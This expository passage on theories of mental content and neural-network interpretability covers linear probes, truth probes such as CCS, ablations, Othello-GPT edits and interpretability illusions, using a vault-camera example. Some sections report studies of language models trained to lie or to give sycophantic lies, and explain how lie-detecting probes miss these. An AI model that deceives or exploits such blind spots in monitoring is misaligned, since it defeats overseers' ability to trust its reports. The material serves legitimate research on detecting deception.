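The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports an earlier objection by Adams and Aizawa that microelectrodes could trigger a brain state whether or not dogs do, which violates Fodor's second condition. This takes surgery in a brain, but researchers routinely do the equivalent in neural networks. In an intervention, they write a value directly into a unit and watch how the output changes. The unit takes that value whether or not diamonds have any effect on it. Every unit in a network can be set this way, so on a strict reading of Fodor's theory, none of them has content.

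Perfect copies are also a problem. If the network can't distinguish a diamond from a glass copy, any change that stops one from triggering the unit also stops the other. The dependence is symmetric, so the unit means neither *diamond* nor *glass copy*. The encyclopedia makes this point with jadeite and nephrite, two minerals that people once couldn't tell apart.

Cummins suspects that Fodor has the explanation backwards. He imagines a tribe that needs mice for a potion. Mice are so rare that the children learn to catch them by practising on shrews, and one girl, Broomhilda, has never seen a mouse. Shrews trigger her mental state because the tribe wants mice, and mice would trigger it because she practised on shrews, so neither connection is more basic. On Fodor's theory, the state would mean *shrew or mouse*, but Cummins insists that it means *mouse*. Fodor can reply that only Broomhilda's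 present dispositions count, but Cummins finds this restriction ad hoc.

Developers who trained the vault's network on glass replicas because they couldn't afford diamonds would be in the tribe's position. If a unit in their network means *diamond*, this has to do with the purpose of the training, which a purely causal theory cannot take into account.

### Diamonds met only in text

A large language model learns to predict the next piece of a text. If text is its only input, diamonds can affect it only indirectly, through people who write about them and developers who train the model on the writing. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue that this indirect connection satisfies the causal condition on content, though they think content also requires a suitable history of selection or learning. Most people likewise have never been near enriched uranium, but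 they can think about it because they learned of it from others.

Coelho Mollo and Millière also point out that the world affects the form of texts. For example, people tend to report events in the order they happened, so word order carries some information about the order of events. They don't think adding images would solve the problem by itself. If a model's vector for the word "dog" is tied to its vector for pictures of dogs, we still have to explain what the second vector is about, and the camera unit shows how hard that can be.

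A thought experiment by Bender and Koller (2020) suggests the opposite conclusion. Two English speakers are stranded on neighbouring islands and send each other telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A superintelligent octopus that knows no English taps the cable and learns the statistical patterns in the messages. Then it cuts the cable and answers both people itself. Its messages may look sensible, but intuitively the octopus doesn't mean anything by "coconut".

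In the original version, the octopus fails when one of the castaways asks about something like building a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière drop this part because current language models often give plausible answers to such questions. In their version, the castaways may never notice the change. The messages still seem meaningless, and they set out to counter this intuition.

The octopus does have a causal connection to coconuts, though. Coconuts led the castaways to send certain messages, and those messages shaped its replies. If its signals mean nothing, a causal chain must not be enough for meaning, and Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that it isn't. Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between expressions and what a speaker intends to communicate. The octopus may have no such intention, but it could still have internal states that are about coconuts.

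The longer causal chain also brings back the problem from the vault. Suppose a state in a language model is active whenever the input text concerns diamonds. Diamonds can activate the state only through texts, but existing texts about diamonds would still activate it if diamonds stopped influencing what people write. By Fodor's conditions, the state is therefore about a kind of text rather than about diamonds.

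On the crude causal theory, novels and lies about diamonds count toward the diamond state's content as much as true reports do, because they activate the state just as reliably. Many of these activations aren't errors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of someone who hears the question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?" and thinks of dogs. The person has no false belief, but a theory of content must still explain why the thought isn't partly about the question. This is the ordinary case for a language model, since a prompt asking which gem is hardest can activate the diamond state without any error by the model.

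## What a linear probe does and does not show

Without relying on any theory of content, researchers often say that a network represents a property if they can train a linear probe to predict it from the network's activations. A probe measures covariation, so the objections to covariation theories apply to it too. It also learns from labelled examples, so its score depends on the labels and the probe as well as the network.

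### Training and scoring

To build a probe for "diamond present", researchers run the network on many scenes and record the activation vector h at one layer. They freeze the network, so that its weights don't change, and label each scene by whether the diamond was there. Then they search for a list of weights w and a number b such that

p = σ(w · h + b)

is close to 1 for scenes with a diamond and close to 0 for the others. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If there are more than two possible labels, the probe has one list of weights per label and picks the label with the highest score. Finally, the researchers test the probe on held-out scenes, which they didn't use to find w and b, and report how often it is right.

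*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, a 2026 paper on the choice of probes, gives some practical reasons to use a weighted sum rather than a more powerful probe. Linear probes are easy to train and to compare across layers, and they are hard to mistake for networks that solve the task themselves. Another reason is that the next layer normally starts by taking weighted sums of h, so a unit there could detect anything that a linear probe can.

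The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks encode a concept, such as sentiment or factual truth, as one direction or a small set of directions in activation space. *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) calls this the prevailing view in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the computations inside networks.

### Right in 99% of cases, wrong about every fake

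Suppose a probe for "diamond present" reads only the camera unit. The best it can do is answer "yes" when the unit fires and "no" when it doesn't. It is right when the diamond is in place (90% of cases) and when the image shows an empty pedestal (9%), and wrong whenever the feed is fake (1%). So its accuracy is 99%, but it fails in the cases the vault's owner worries about. A probe that always answered "yes" would be right in 90% of cases.

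Many studies report a different score, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. The AUROC is 1 for a perfect probe, 0.5 for guessing, and 0 for a probe that ranks every pair wrongly. The camera-unit probe gets 0.95, which also looks reassuring.

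Giving the probe access to the diamond unit helps only if the training set includes correctly labelled fake feeds. Without them, the two units always fire together, so any division of the weight between them fits the labels equally well. Researchers often add a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, which here selects the probe with equal weights. Because the diamond is present in about nine tenths of the training cases, this probe is biased towards "yes", and it still outputs "yes" for a fake feed, which triggers only the camera unit.

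Jayabahu's *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) creates this situation in real language models and calls it perfect aliasing. In a game, the prompt gives the model a secret bit (0 or 1), which it should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. On ally trials, the true bit always equals the answer the game requires, so a probe trained on these trials could be tracking either one.

Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B, an open-weight model from Google, until it lied in every rival trial of the evaluation. At the final layer, a probe trained only on ally trials had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit on rival trials. The bit was still linearly decodable, since probes trained on both ally and rival trials scored 1.000 on the same activations. The low score therefore doesn't show that the model had hidden or lost the truth. The probes trained on both kinds of trial had about twice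 as many training examples, and they may have read a stored copy of the prompt. The vault's owner can't train such a probe, because that requires correct labels for the deceptive cases.

Two probes that look equally good in training can disagree sharply on other data. For one version of the prompt given to Llama-3.1-8B, Jayabahu compared a probe trained on that version with one trained on a different version. Both classified every held-out ally trial correctly, but on the same rival trials they had AUROCs of 0.080 and 0.986.

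### Random networks and random labels

A high score may also reflect very little of what the network learned. Zhang and Bowman showed in 2018 that probes do surprisingly well on networks with random weights. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, again compared trained and random networks, this time using ELMo. ELMo is a language model whose lowest layer gives each word a fixed vector and whose higher layers add context. They kept the trained word vectors and replaced all weights above them with random ones. A probe for parts of speech, such as noun or verb, was right 97.8% of the time on the trained network's first context layer and 95.7% on the random one. A random layer still passes along a good deal of information about the words it receives.

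Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, created a control task by randomly assigning each word in the vocabulary one of 45 part-of-speech tags, so "dog" might be labelled a preposition wherever it occurs. A probe can do well on this task only by memorising each word's tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

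On ELMo's first context layer, a linear probe got 97.2% of the real tags and 71.2% of the random tags right, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer got 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. This is a good argument for using linear probes, though 71.2% is still a lot of memorising. With 1,024 activations and 45 tags, even a linear probe has about 46,000 weights.

Voita and Titov propose measuring how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. In their setup, Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. She sends a small batch uncompressed, and they both train the same probe on it. She uses the probe's predictions to compress the next batch, they retrain on everything sent so far, and they repeat this until Bob has all the labels. If the labels follow a simple pattern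 in the activations, the probe learns it early, so the whole message is short.

| Part-of-speech probes on ELMo | Accuracy | Message length (kilobits) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed word vectors: real tags / random tags | 93.7% / 96.3% | 173 / 302 |
| First context layer: real tags / random tags | 97.5% / 91.9% | 96 / 515 |
| First context layer, real tags: trained / random network | 97.8% / 95.7% | 192 / 294 |

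The last row uses a different dataset, so its message lengths can't be compared with those in the rows above. On the fixed word vectors, the probe is more accurate for random tags than for real ones, but the message for random tags is much longer.

None of these controls addresses the problem in the vault. High selectivity makes it less likely that the probe learned the task by itself, but it doesn't show which of two correlated properties the network encodes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, therefore goes too far in taking high selectivity to indicate that a representation "genuinely encodes the target property". A probe that reads only the camera unit has one weight and can hardly memorise anything, so it could do little better than guess on a control task. It would count as selective, but it would still be wrong about every fake feed.

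Researchers can design controls to test a particular rival explanation for a probe's success. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning will work when copied into another run. Earlier states work more often, so a probe could score well by detecting a state's position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. The real probes beat this control by an average AUROC of 0.284 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so they detect more than position.

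### If the input already contains the information

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, question whether probing tells us about networks at all. A network computes its activations from its input, and processing can't add information. If S is a sentence, R the network's representation of it and T the grammatical property of interest, then

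I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S),

where I is mutual information. If different sentences always get different representations, one could in principle recover the sentence from R, and the two sides are equal. A perfect probe would then find exactly the information that was in the sentence to begin with, whatever the network had learned.

Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers who want to measure information should use the most powerful probe they can train. They also see nothing wrong with memorisation, which they consider part of knowing a language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises a related doubt about control tasks, which assign each word a fixed random tag, after its own probe got 74.48% of these tags right. Because the tag is fixed, a representation that encodes the word's identity already determines it.

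In the vault, the footage and the log together determine whether the diamond is there, so a powerful enough probe could read the answer from the raw input without the network. But the owner can't interpret the log, and the network may put the same information into a more convenient format. Pimentel and colleagues accept that probes could measure this "ease of extraction", although they don't know how to define it. Voita and Titov's message length is one way to make it precise.

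Even an easily readable property may have nothing to do with the network's task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version, they kept only pairs in which both sentences were in the past tense, so tense couldn't help with the task. A probe could still tell past from present tense in new sentences 82.8% of the time, compared with 82.9% for the same kind of network trained on an equal number of unfiltered pairs. (The probe had a hidden layer, so it wasn't linear.)

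Most of this came from the pretrained word vectors used at the start of training. When the networks started from random word vectors instead, the two figures fell to 63.1% and 63.8%, which is still better than guessing. In another experiment, Ravichander and colleagues inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings in an artificial task for which it was irrelevant. The probe still detected the letter well above chance, though less well in smaller networks, which suggests that networks with spare capacity keep some information irrelevant to their task.

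*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, a 2026 study of models that control robots, separates three claims that people often confuse. A property is weakly decodable if a probe predicts it on new data of the same kind as the training data. It is strongly decodable if the same probe, without retraining, stays accurate when researchers deliberately change the factors that the property depends on. It is steerable if the model uses the signal for its decisions, which can only be tested by intervening. The diamond's presence is weakly decodable from the camera unit, but it isn't strongly decodable, because the probe's output stays the same when someone removes the diamond and fakes the feed.

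*Beyond Decodability* (2026) also recommends running the prediction in reverse, from properties to activations, as neuroscientists do with brain recordings. In the vault, a model that predicts the camera unit's activation from both "the image shows a diamond" and "the diamond is there" would put all its weight on the first property. This too works only if the data include fake feeds.

### Probes for truth

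Truth is a hard case because so much else goes along with it. True statements also tend to be the ones that people make, believe and agree with. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find a language model's "latent knowledge" without any human labels, which would avoid copying human mistakes. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns each yes-or-no question into two texts, x⁺ with the answer "yes" and x⁻ with the answer "no". It subtracts the average activation of all the "yes" texts from each "yes" text, and likewise for "no", so that the probe can't simply detect the last word. It then looks for a linear probe p that minimises

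[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}².

The first term is small if the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second term penalizes a probe that always gives 0.5, which would also make the first term small.

CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy. The models' own answers, after Burns and colleagues balanced them between the two options, averaged 67.2%, and a probe trained on correct labels averaged 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions before the real ones. For UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, this reduced the accuracy of the model's answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%.

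But many properties satisfy the formula, as Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. For any property h that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the others, we can set p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. The probabilities add up to 1 and one of them is 0, so both terms of the formula are 0. Whether the image shows a diamond and what a human would answer are both such properties. The proof doesn't show that a linear probe can express every such property, or that training will find it.

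Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested what CCS finds in practice. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts containing film reviews and ran them through Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. Accuracy on whether the review was positive fell to 50%, and many of the CCS probes detected which word had been added with 100% accuracy. In another test, the prompt included the opinion of a character named Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that CCS implicitly assumes that knowledge is the most prominent difference left after subtracting the "yes" and "no" averages. A probe that predicts Alice's opinion is a small-scale version of the human simulator, and nothing in CCS favors the truth over her opinion.

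Probes trained on labelled statements can also fail to generalise. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested CCS and a supervised method, and found that both failed in very basic ways. The supervised probes, for instance, failed on statements containing "not". A probe may have learned how closely the words in a statement are associated, rather than whether the statement is true. "Beijing" and "China" are closely associated in both the true statement "Beijing is in China" and the false statement "Beijing is not in China".

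Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, built datasets to separate such properties from truth. They used simple statements about cities, translations and numbers, along with negated versions. In the city statements, truth had a correlation of 0.85 with how probable LLaMA-2-70B found the text. In the negated ones, the correlation was −0.63. A probe that works on both can't just be detecting probable text. Their preferred direction is the average activation for true statements minus the average for false ones,

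w = μ(true) − μ(false),

which generalised about as well as directions from other methods. In the early layers of the 13-billion-parameter model, the activations for true and false city statements differ in the opposite direction from those for the negated statements. Later the two directions become perpendicular, and later still they line up. Marks and Tegmark conclude that large enough models linearly represent the truth of factual statements, partly because changing activations along these directions made models treat false statements as true.

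More recent work supports a narrower claim. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple statements without "not" were nearly perfect on such statements from layer 4 onward. On negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 almost always ranked false statements above true ones (AUROC of about 0). In the middle layers, the same kind of probe handled negation well.

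*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested whether probes trained on one kind of truth or lying work on other kinds in Llama-3.3-70B. Probes trained on any one of five types of true and false statements worked on the other four. But neither these probes nor earlier ones detected sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear. Training on all the types together worked well on all of them, so some direction does separate truth from falsehood across the whole collection, but finding it required labels from every type.

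The results are worse for models trained to lie. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested four lie detectors, including two activation probes, on 31 open-weight models. When prompts induced the lies, all four worked better on more capable models. Both probes did much worse on 13 models trained to state the opposite of a belief that shows up in their written reasoning. A detector that reads the reasoning still had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, in part because the selection favoured beliefs visible there.

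Even a perfect truth probe would miss some deception. In *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, Berger (2026) finds that some models reliably mislead without saying anything false.

### The case for taking linear structure seriously

Decodability alone is evidence only that, in cases like the labelled ones, the activations vary with the label in a way that a unit in the next layer could use. A linear probe's failure to decode the label isn't good evidence that the information is missing. In Jayabahu's game, the prescribed answer and the speaker's role together determine the secret bit, but no weighted sum of the two can recover it. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a nonlinear probe that recovers syntax more accurately than comparable linear ones in several languages.

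I think the best evidence comes from probes that succeed on cases their training labels don't settle. Labels for statements without "not" fit close association as well as they fit truth. If a probe trained only on such statements also classifies negated statements correctly, as probes from the middle layers do, the labels can't explain its success. The network itself must separate statements by something closer to truth than to association, and this difference must be prominent enough for the probe to find. Similarly, if a probe trained without fake feeds correctly output "no" when given one, we would learn something about the network.

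There are also reasons to expect linear structure. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025), Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues trained a one-layer toy model on text in which true statements tend to occur with true ones and false with false, so telling them apart helps to predict what comes next. The model first memorised individual facts and then, over a longer period, learned to separate true from false linearly, which improved its predictions. The paper reports a similar pattern in pretrained language models. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) argues that the architecture of language models itself favours linear structure. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) shows that one can construct linear probes without training them on labels, using an account of how a representation combines words with their roles, such as subject and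 object.

These results make it hard to dismiss linear directions as products of the probe, but they don't settle what the directions represent. Marks and Tegmark deliberately chose uncontroversial statements, so the true statements in their curated datasets are always the ones people generally accept. Adding common misconceptions would separate truth from popular opinion, but not from the labelers' own beliefs, because they label statements according to what they believe at the time.

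## Whether the network uses what a probe can read

A probe could read the diamond unit perfectly even if every later layer gave it zero weight, so researchers have to intervene on a state to find out whether the network uses it. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding 2023) uses such interventions in a general test of whether part of a network represents a property.

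### Three criteria and their tests

Harding divides a network at some layer into an upstream part, which turns an input s into an activation vector h(s), and a downstream part, which turns h(s) into an output. The network performs a task, and some measure, such as a loss, tells how good each output is. The activations at that layer represent a property Z if

1. they carry information about Z,
2. the network uses this information to perform the task, and
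3. an activation vector could, at least in principle, misrepresent Z.

Philosophers of cognitive science widely accept conditions like these, and Harding offers them as building blocks for different theories rather than as a complete theory. The third condition matters for explaining failures. Suppose BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, has learned to judge grammar and rejects the correct sentence "John danced waltzes across the room". A researcher suspects that it represented "waltzes" as a verb. This explanation makes sense only if representing a word's part of speech wrongly differs from not representing it at all.

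A probe that does well on held-out inputs shows that the activations carry information about Z. Its average loss in bits is never smaller than the uncertainty about Z that remains given the activations, so a low loss guarantees a minimum amount of mutual information. For the camera unit and the diamond, the best probe's loss guarantees the 0.39 bits calculated earlier.

The test for use is an ablation, an edit that makes the activation vector less informative about Z and leaves everything else alone. What counts is how informative the vector is to the downstream part, and nobody knows exactly how that part reads Z. Harding therefore uses probes as stand-ins for it. If g(h) is the list of probabilities that a probe g assigns to the possible labels, and H is entropy, the edit a must satisfy

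H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h))

for every successful probe that is a plausible stand-in. The edit must also leave the probes for every other property Y roughly where they were:

D(g_Y(h) ‖ g_Y(a(h))) ≈ 0.

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are the same and is larger the more they differ. If an edit meets both conditions and makes the output worse, the network was using the information about Z on that input.

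To test for misrepresentation, a researcher edits the activations to move the probes' predictions towards the true label instead of making them uncertain, again without disturbing other properties. If the network's output improves, the original activation vector misrepresented Z. In the BERT example, the researcher would edit the activations until the part-of-speech probes favoured "noun" for "waltzes", then check whether BERT gave "grammatical" a higher probability.

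In a later version of the paper, Harding defines misrepresentation less strictly. A representation is incorrect if it leads the downstream part to treat the input as having a label it doesn't have, which usually but not always makes the output worse. This seems right, since two errors can cancel out. In the same version, Harding also suggests keeping the stand-in probes linear and no larger than their accuracy requires, unless there is evidence to the contrary.

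### The tests on the camera unit

Suppose that the vault's predictor only forecasts whether the next frame will show a diamond. Its downstream part reads the camera unit's activation c, normally 1 or 0, and gives a diamond the probability

p = σ(9.2c − 4.6),

which is 0.99 if the unit fires and 0.01 if it is silent. A probe for "the image shows a diamond" could use the same formula. The loss is −log₂ of the probability that the predictor gave to what actually happened. A separate unit tracks whether the lights are on, and the probe for the lights reads only that unit.

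In an ordinary scene, the unit fires and the next frame shows the diamond again. To ablate the information about the image, we set c to 0.5. The probe's output drops from 0.99 to 0.5, and its entropy rises from 0.08 bits to 1 bit, as the test requires. The output of the probe for the lights doesn't change. The forecast also drops to 0.5, and the loss rises from 0.01 bits to 1 bit, so the predictor was using the information.

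For the other test, suppose a reflection once keeps the unit silent although the image shows a diamond. The predictor then assigns a probability of only 0.01 to a diamond in the next frame. A diamond appears, so the loss is 6.6 bits. The unit has misrepresented the image, and correcting it by setting c to 1 lowers the loss to 0.01 bits.

The ablation seems to work because we checked only the lights. The full condition covers every other property, including whether the diamond is there, and a probe for that may read the camera unit too. If it does, setting c to 0.5 makes both probes uncertain, and no edit to this unit can change one without changing the other. Harding expects such cases, because researchers can control for only a finite list of properties, which they should choose by asking what rival explanations are plausible. If two properties are so closely correlated that no edit separates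 them, it may be indeterminate which one the activations represent. The vault's owner, though, needs to tell these two properties apart.

### Removing grammar from BERT

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, ablated BERT's activations to test whether it uses grammatical information to predict words. They trained a linear classifier to read a property, such as part of speech, from the activations that BERT's word-prediction layer receives. Then they removed the directions the classifier relied on, trained a new classifier on what was left, and repeated this until no classifier did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. Finally, they had BERT predict words from the altered activations.

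Any damage to the activations might make the predictions worse, so Elazar and colleagues removed an equal number of random directions for comparison. They also gave the correct labels back as extra inputs and retrained the prediction layer. If accuracy recovered, the missing property was enough to explain the drop.

With the words visible in the input, BERT got about 94% of its predictions right before any removal. Removing information about coarse parts of speech (12 categories) lowered its accuracy to 61.9%, compared with 89.7% after random removal. A linear probe detected whether a word starts a phrase with 85.1% accuracy, compared with 59.3% for guessing, but removing this information slightly raised BERT's accuracy, from 94.0% to 94.2%. Elazar and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may already have finished using it.

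Across the six properties studied, the probe's accuracy didn't correlate with the damage from removing information about the property, though six is a small sample. The results also depend on the setting. When BERT had to predict words hidden from it, as in its training, removing information about where phrases end reduced its accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while random removal reduced it to 57.3%.

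The largest effect was for syntactic relations, such as being the subject or the object of a verb, where accuracy fell to 7.1%. But here the method had removed 738 directions from vectors with only 768 numbers, and random removal alone reduced accuracy to 12.3%. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment for three properties and compared the original method with two that alter the activations less. Mean projection removes one direction per label, the difference between the average activation for that label and the average for all the others. LEACE provably removes everything a linear probe could use to read the property.

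| BERT's accuracy after removing the property / random directions (94.1% before) | Syntactic relations | Fine parts of speech | Coarse parts of speech |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original method, repeated | 8.7% / 4.7% | 14.6% / 4.9% | 73.0% / 90.2% |
| Mean projection | 79.5% / 94.0% | 65.4% / 93.9% | 86.9% / 94.1% |
| LEACE | 86.8% / 93.7% | 71.0% / 94.0% | 90.2% / 94.0% |

When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues repeated the original method, random removal did more damage than targeted removal for two of the three properties, so the method gives no evidence that BERT uses those two. The gentler methods give such evidence, but the effects are much smaller. Removing syntactic relations lowered BERT's accuracy by 7 or 15 percentage points instead of 85. Removing coarse parts of speech with either gentle method lowered accuracy by 68 points on determiners, such as "the", and not at all on verbs.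 This pattern makes sense because grammar narrows the choice of determiner far more than the choice of verb.

These methods remove only linear information. Harding points out that a nonlinear probe can still find a property after the original method has removed the linear information about it, so a network that reads the property nonlinearly might still use it.

The control that gives the labels back would also mislead us in the vault example. Suppose we erased the camera unit, gave the predictor the label "the diamond is there", and retrained its last layer. The label matches the image in 99% of cases, so the forecasts would recover almost completely. We would then have the same evidence that the predictor had been using information about the diamond as Elazar and colleagues have that their model uses information about parts of speech.

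### Changing the board in Othello-GPT

A more demanding test is to write a specific false value into the network and check whether the output changes as that value implies. Li and colleagues (2023) did this in *Emergent World Representations* with a network they called Othello-GPT. In the board game Othello, each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour, so which moves are legal depends on the colours of discs all over the board.

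Li and colleagues trained an eight-layer network to predict the next move in a game from the earlier moves. It never received the rules or a picture of the board. After the network was trained on the larger of two datasets, about 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal in 0.01% of cases, compared with 93% before training.

They then trained probes to tell whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong more than 20% of the time. Probes with a hidden layer had an error rate as low as 1.7%, compared with 26.2% on a network with random weights.

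To change the board, they picked a square and adjusted the activation vector in small steps until the probe gave a different answer for that square. They repeated the edit in later layers, which might otherwise have recomputed the true board from the moves. Then they compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both the illegal moves it included and the legal ones it missed. The network averaged 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. On boards that no legal game could produce, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network can't have memorised continuations for those boards from its training games.

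The linear probes did poorly because their labels recorded each disc's colour, while the network tracked whether the disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) used the second kind of label in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. Their linear probes were more than 99% accurate, and adding or subtracting a single direction was enough to change a square in the network's representation of the board. A disc's colour depends on both this label and whose turn it is, and no weighted sum of the two can recover it, just as with the secret bit in Jayabahu's game.

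In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard extended the work to seven language models and found that all seven learned the layout of the board. This adds to the evidence that such networks carry the information, but the main evidence that they use it still comes from the interventions.

Harding warns that step-by-step edits of this kind can also alter other properties, and proposes adding a penalty whenever the output of a probe for another property changes. In Othello-GPT, this would mean penalising changes to the other 63 squares. The results suggest that side effects were small anyway, since accidentally altering another square would often have led to wrong moves.

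### When an edit works through a dormant unit

An edit can have exactly the predicted effect even if the network never uses the edited direction on real inputs. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) describe how this happens in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, and three units are enough to reproduce it in the vault. The camera unit c drives the forecast. An idle unit u fires whenever c does, but the downstream part gives it no weight. A dormant unit d is 0 on every real input, though it would affect the forecast if it ever changed. The score for "the next frame shows a diamond" is

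c + 2d.

The direction halfway between u and d ignores c. A probe that reads only this direction is always right about the image, because u is. We can also test the direction by intervention. A scene with a diamond in the image has (c, u, d) = (1, 1, 0), and a scene without one has (0, 0, 0). To give the first scene the second scene's value along this direction, we subtract 0.5 from both u and d, which gives (1, 0.5, −0.5). The score falls from 1 to 1 − 1 = 0, the same as in a scene without a diamond.

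So the direction passes both the probe test and the intervention test, although the network's normal behavior doesn't depend on it. When the edit is split, copying u alone from the other scene has no effect because u has no weight, and copying d alone has no effect because d is 0 in both scenes. Makelov and colleagues call such results an interpretability illusion and report examples from real language models.

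Wu and colleagues (2024) disagree in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They show that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under the proposed definition, and they attribute the examples from real models to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their edits. It is therefore unclear how common such illusions are, but the three-unit example shows that they are possible.

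In the example, d = −0.5 never occurs on a real input, which is a warning sign. Harding raises the general worry that an edit may push the activations so far from their usual values that the network behaves strangely. This risk grows with the number of layers downstream. An intervention can also fail to reveal real use if a backup mechanism compensates for the damage.

Researchers can avoid unusual activation values by replacing the whole vector with one from another real input that differs only in the property of interest. Harding objects that this assumes the network represents the other input correctly. If BERT mistakenly represents "waltzes" as a verb, activations from another sentence help only if BERT represents the part of speech correctly there, and the choice of sentence doesn't guarantee that.

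### Maps that fit any algorithm

Many researchers hope to show that a network implements a whole algorithm, not only that it uses one property. The theory of causal abstraction makes this claim precise. Researchers look for a map between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. The network implements the algorithm under that map if changing a variable in the algorithm always has the same effect on the output as making the corresponding change to the activations.

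Sutter and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that this condition becomes trivial if any map is allowed. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, any network can then be mapped onto any algorithm. A flexible enough map, like a powerful enough probe, can recover the input from activations that preserve it and then calculate the algorithm's variables itself. It can implement a change to a variable by selecting an activation vector that makes the network give the required output.

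They also tested this on language models with random weights, which can't complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. Their maps still matched the algorithm for this task in 100% of interventions. By the same method, one could presumably find a "diamond" variable in an untrained vault predictor.

The usual remedy is to allow only linear maps. Sutter and colleagues see a dilemma, because some networks may use nonlinear codes, but once we allow nonlinear maps we have no principled way to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity. Harding faces the same choice in deciding which probes can stand in for the downstream part of the network, and calls it an open problem.

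*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* recommends studying these questions in connection with generalisation and prediction. A map that only stores answers for known inputs will fail on new ones, but a map powerful enough to learn the whole algorithm could succeed on them. A better reason to restrict the maps is that the network itself is limited in what it can use. Its next layer begins with weighted sums, so that layer can't directly use a variable that takes a long calculation to recover. This doesn't justify linear maps in every case, because several later layers together can read a nonlinear code.

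### Use by whom, and for what

Some researchers call a state a representation without requiring proof that the system uses it. *Use and usability* sorts the concepts of representation in philosophy, neuroscience and computer science into three levels. At the first level, an internal state represents anything it carries information about, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement. The second level requires that the information be relevant to the system's goals or be in a format that later stages could read, which is roughly what a linear probe tests. The third level requires that the state affect what the system does, which usually takes an intervention to test.

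The paper treats the levels as tools for different purposes and doesn't rank them. For example, someone may memorise the sound of a foreign phrase before learning what it means. The third level would exclude this memory because it doesn't yet affect how they respond to the language, but the memory may help explain how they learn the language later. In an informal poll at a neuroscience conference in 2024, some researchers reported thinking about representations at a higher level than the one they publish at, and none reported the reverse.

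Even the third level doesn't determine what a state is about. Experiments suggest that frogs hunt cardboard cutouts that share only a worm's general shape and movement. Scientists have known for decades which part of the frog's brain controls its strikes at prey, but they still disagree about what activity there represents. A stroke in that area would change the frog's behaviour whatever the activity there represents. So an effect on behaviour is evidence for a particular content only if it is the specific effect we would expect from that content.

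*Use and usability* adds that the same state can have several users and may have different content for each. The state that leads a baby to cry may represent discomfort to the baby, but in the larger system of baby and parent, it represents that the baby needs help. The reporter in the vault example is also an outside user of the predictor's states, so it can treat the camera unit as a sign of the diamond whether or not the predictor does.

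An intervention can show that a forecast depends on a unit without showing what the unit represents. Silencing the camera unit changes the forecast from a diamond to an empty pedestal. It would have the same effect if the unit represented the diamond itself, because a predictor that represents the diamond as gone should forecast an empty pedestal.

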